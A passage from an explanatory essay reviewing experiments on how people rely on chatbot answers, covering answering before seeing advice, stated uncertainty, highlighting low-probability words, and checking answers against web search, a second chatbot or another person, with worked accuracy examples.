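Later results have been less encouraging. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, having to write a response had no detectable benefit. They also cite an experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. People who don't enjoy thinking hard benefited least.

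In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered before seeing any advice, because the researchers thought that showing advice along with the question would exaggerate how much people rely on it. They therefore can't say how much answering first helped. One group received advice that left out the final answer and had to work it out. This group stuck to their own correct answers more often, but took significantly longer.

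Answering before seeing advice probably helps most when people know something about the question. Jones and colleagues' participants answered first, but those who were nearly guessing and got no feedback still followed an always-wrong advisor.

People can answer a question themselves before asking a chatbot, without any special software. But many ask a chatbot to avoid working out the answer, so most will probably answer first only if an employer or teacher requires it.

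### Stated uncertainty

If a chatbot sounds sure of everything, users can't tell from its tone which answers to doubt. Hedged wording can help, as it did in Sunnie Kim's experiment with a medical search engine.

Whether that benefit carries over depends on whether the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose Mira's chatbot is right 90% of the time and expresses doubt about 12 answers in 100, nine of which are wrong. If she works out those 12 herself, she gets about six right. She accepts the other 88, of which 87 are right, so her accuracy rises to 93%. If the chatbot instead expresses doubt about 30 answers chosen at random and she works those out herself, her accuracy is back at 78%.

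Bo and colleagues tested another way of showing uncertainty, highlighting the words to which GPT-4o had given the lowest probability. This affected reliance less than either of their other two remedies and gave people a worse impression of the advice. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit, even when the model is confident in the claim, and a false claim can be made up entirely of high-probability words. Readers would need to know this to interpret the highlighting.

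Biswas and Lin studied real conversations and found that users' responses to an AI's stated doubt were clearest in requests for technical help. After an uncertain reply, these users were somewhat more likely to ask for support and less likely to dispute the reply.

### Checking with a separate source

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked what people do when they can check an answer elsewhere. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot's answers were right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

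Checking was mostly habit. On every question, the same 82 people visited at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 people never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to who checked. The real rate of checking may be lower, because most people invited left when they learned they had to install the extension.

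People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, while visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with another AI tool can be a good alternative to web search. However, they also found that people were no more accurate than usual on the questions where they used those tools most. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools, rather than from the checking. But people may also have checked most on the questions they found hardest, which would hide a real benefit.

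The test was also unusually hard for web search, because the researchers chose questions on which websites conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. Someone who checked it online could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. Search may do better on other questions, but Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people about a fifth more likely to rate false news as true.

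When the chatbot was wrong, participants also agreed more with a warm version than with a neutral one, even though they were free to check. Yazan and colleagues treat this as a particular danger of warmth, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66, against 0.72 when it was wrong). The effect for right answers narrowly missed significance. Warmth seems to have raised agreement in general, without changing how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

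Discernment was linked to one trait, self-rated knowledge of AI and chatbots. People who rated their knowledge more highly were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This is only a correlation, and Puppart and Aru's results suggest that a short text can't produce the same skill.

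A second chatbot can still help people decide what to check. Suppose Mira puts 100 questions to two chatbots that are each right 90% of the time, and looks up the answer in a reliable source whenever they disagree. For simplicity, assume they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

| Of each chatbot's 10 mistakes, the number both make | Answers Mira looks up | Her accuracy afterwards |
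|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated mistakes) | 18 | 99% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 10 (identical mistakes) | 0 | 90% |

If the chatbots' mistakes are unrelated, Mira is almost as accurate with 18 searches as she would be with 100. If they make the same mistakes, she looks up nothing and feels surer of the wrong answers. Real chatbots fall between these cases.

Another person can help in a way that a second chatbot may not. Solomon Asch found that participants made only about a quarter as many mistakes when one other person gave the right answer as when everyone else agreed on the wrong line. His experiment involved lines and social pressure, so the result may not apply to someone alone with a chatbot. Allan Brooks's experience with Gemini does suggest that a source outside the conversation can help someone stop believing what a chatbot has told them. But if Mira asks a friend about the ferry, the friend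 is a separate source only if they haven't asked the same chatbot, so she would do better to check the ferry company's timetable.
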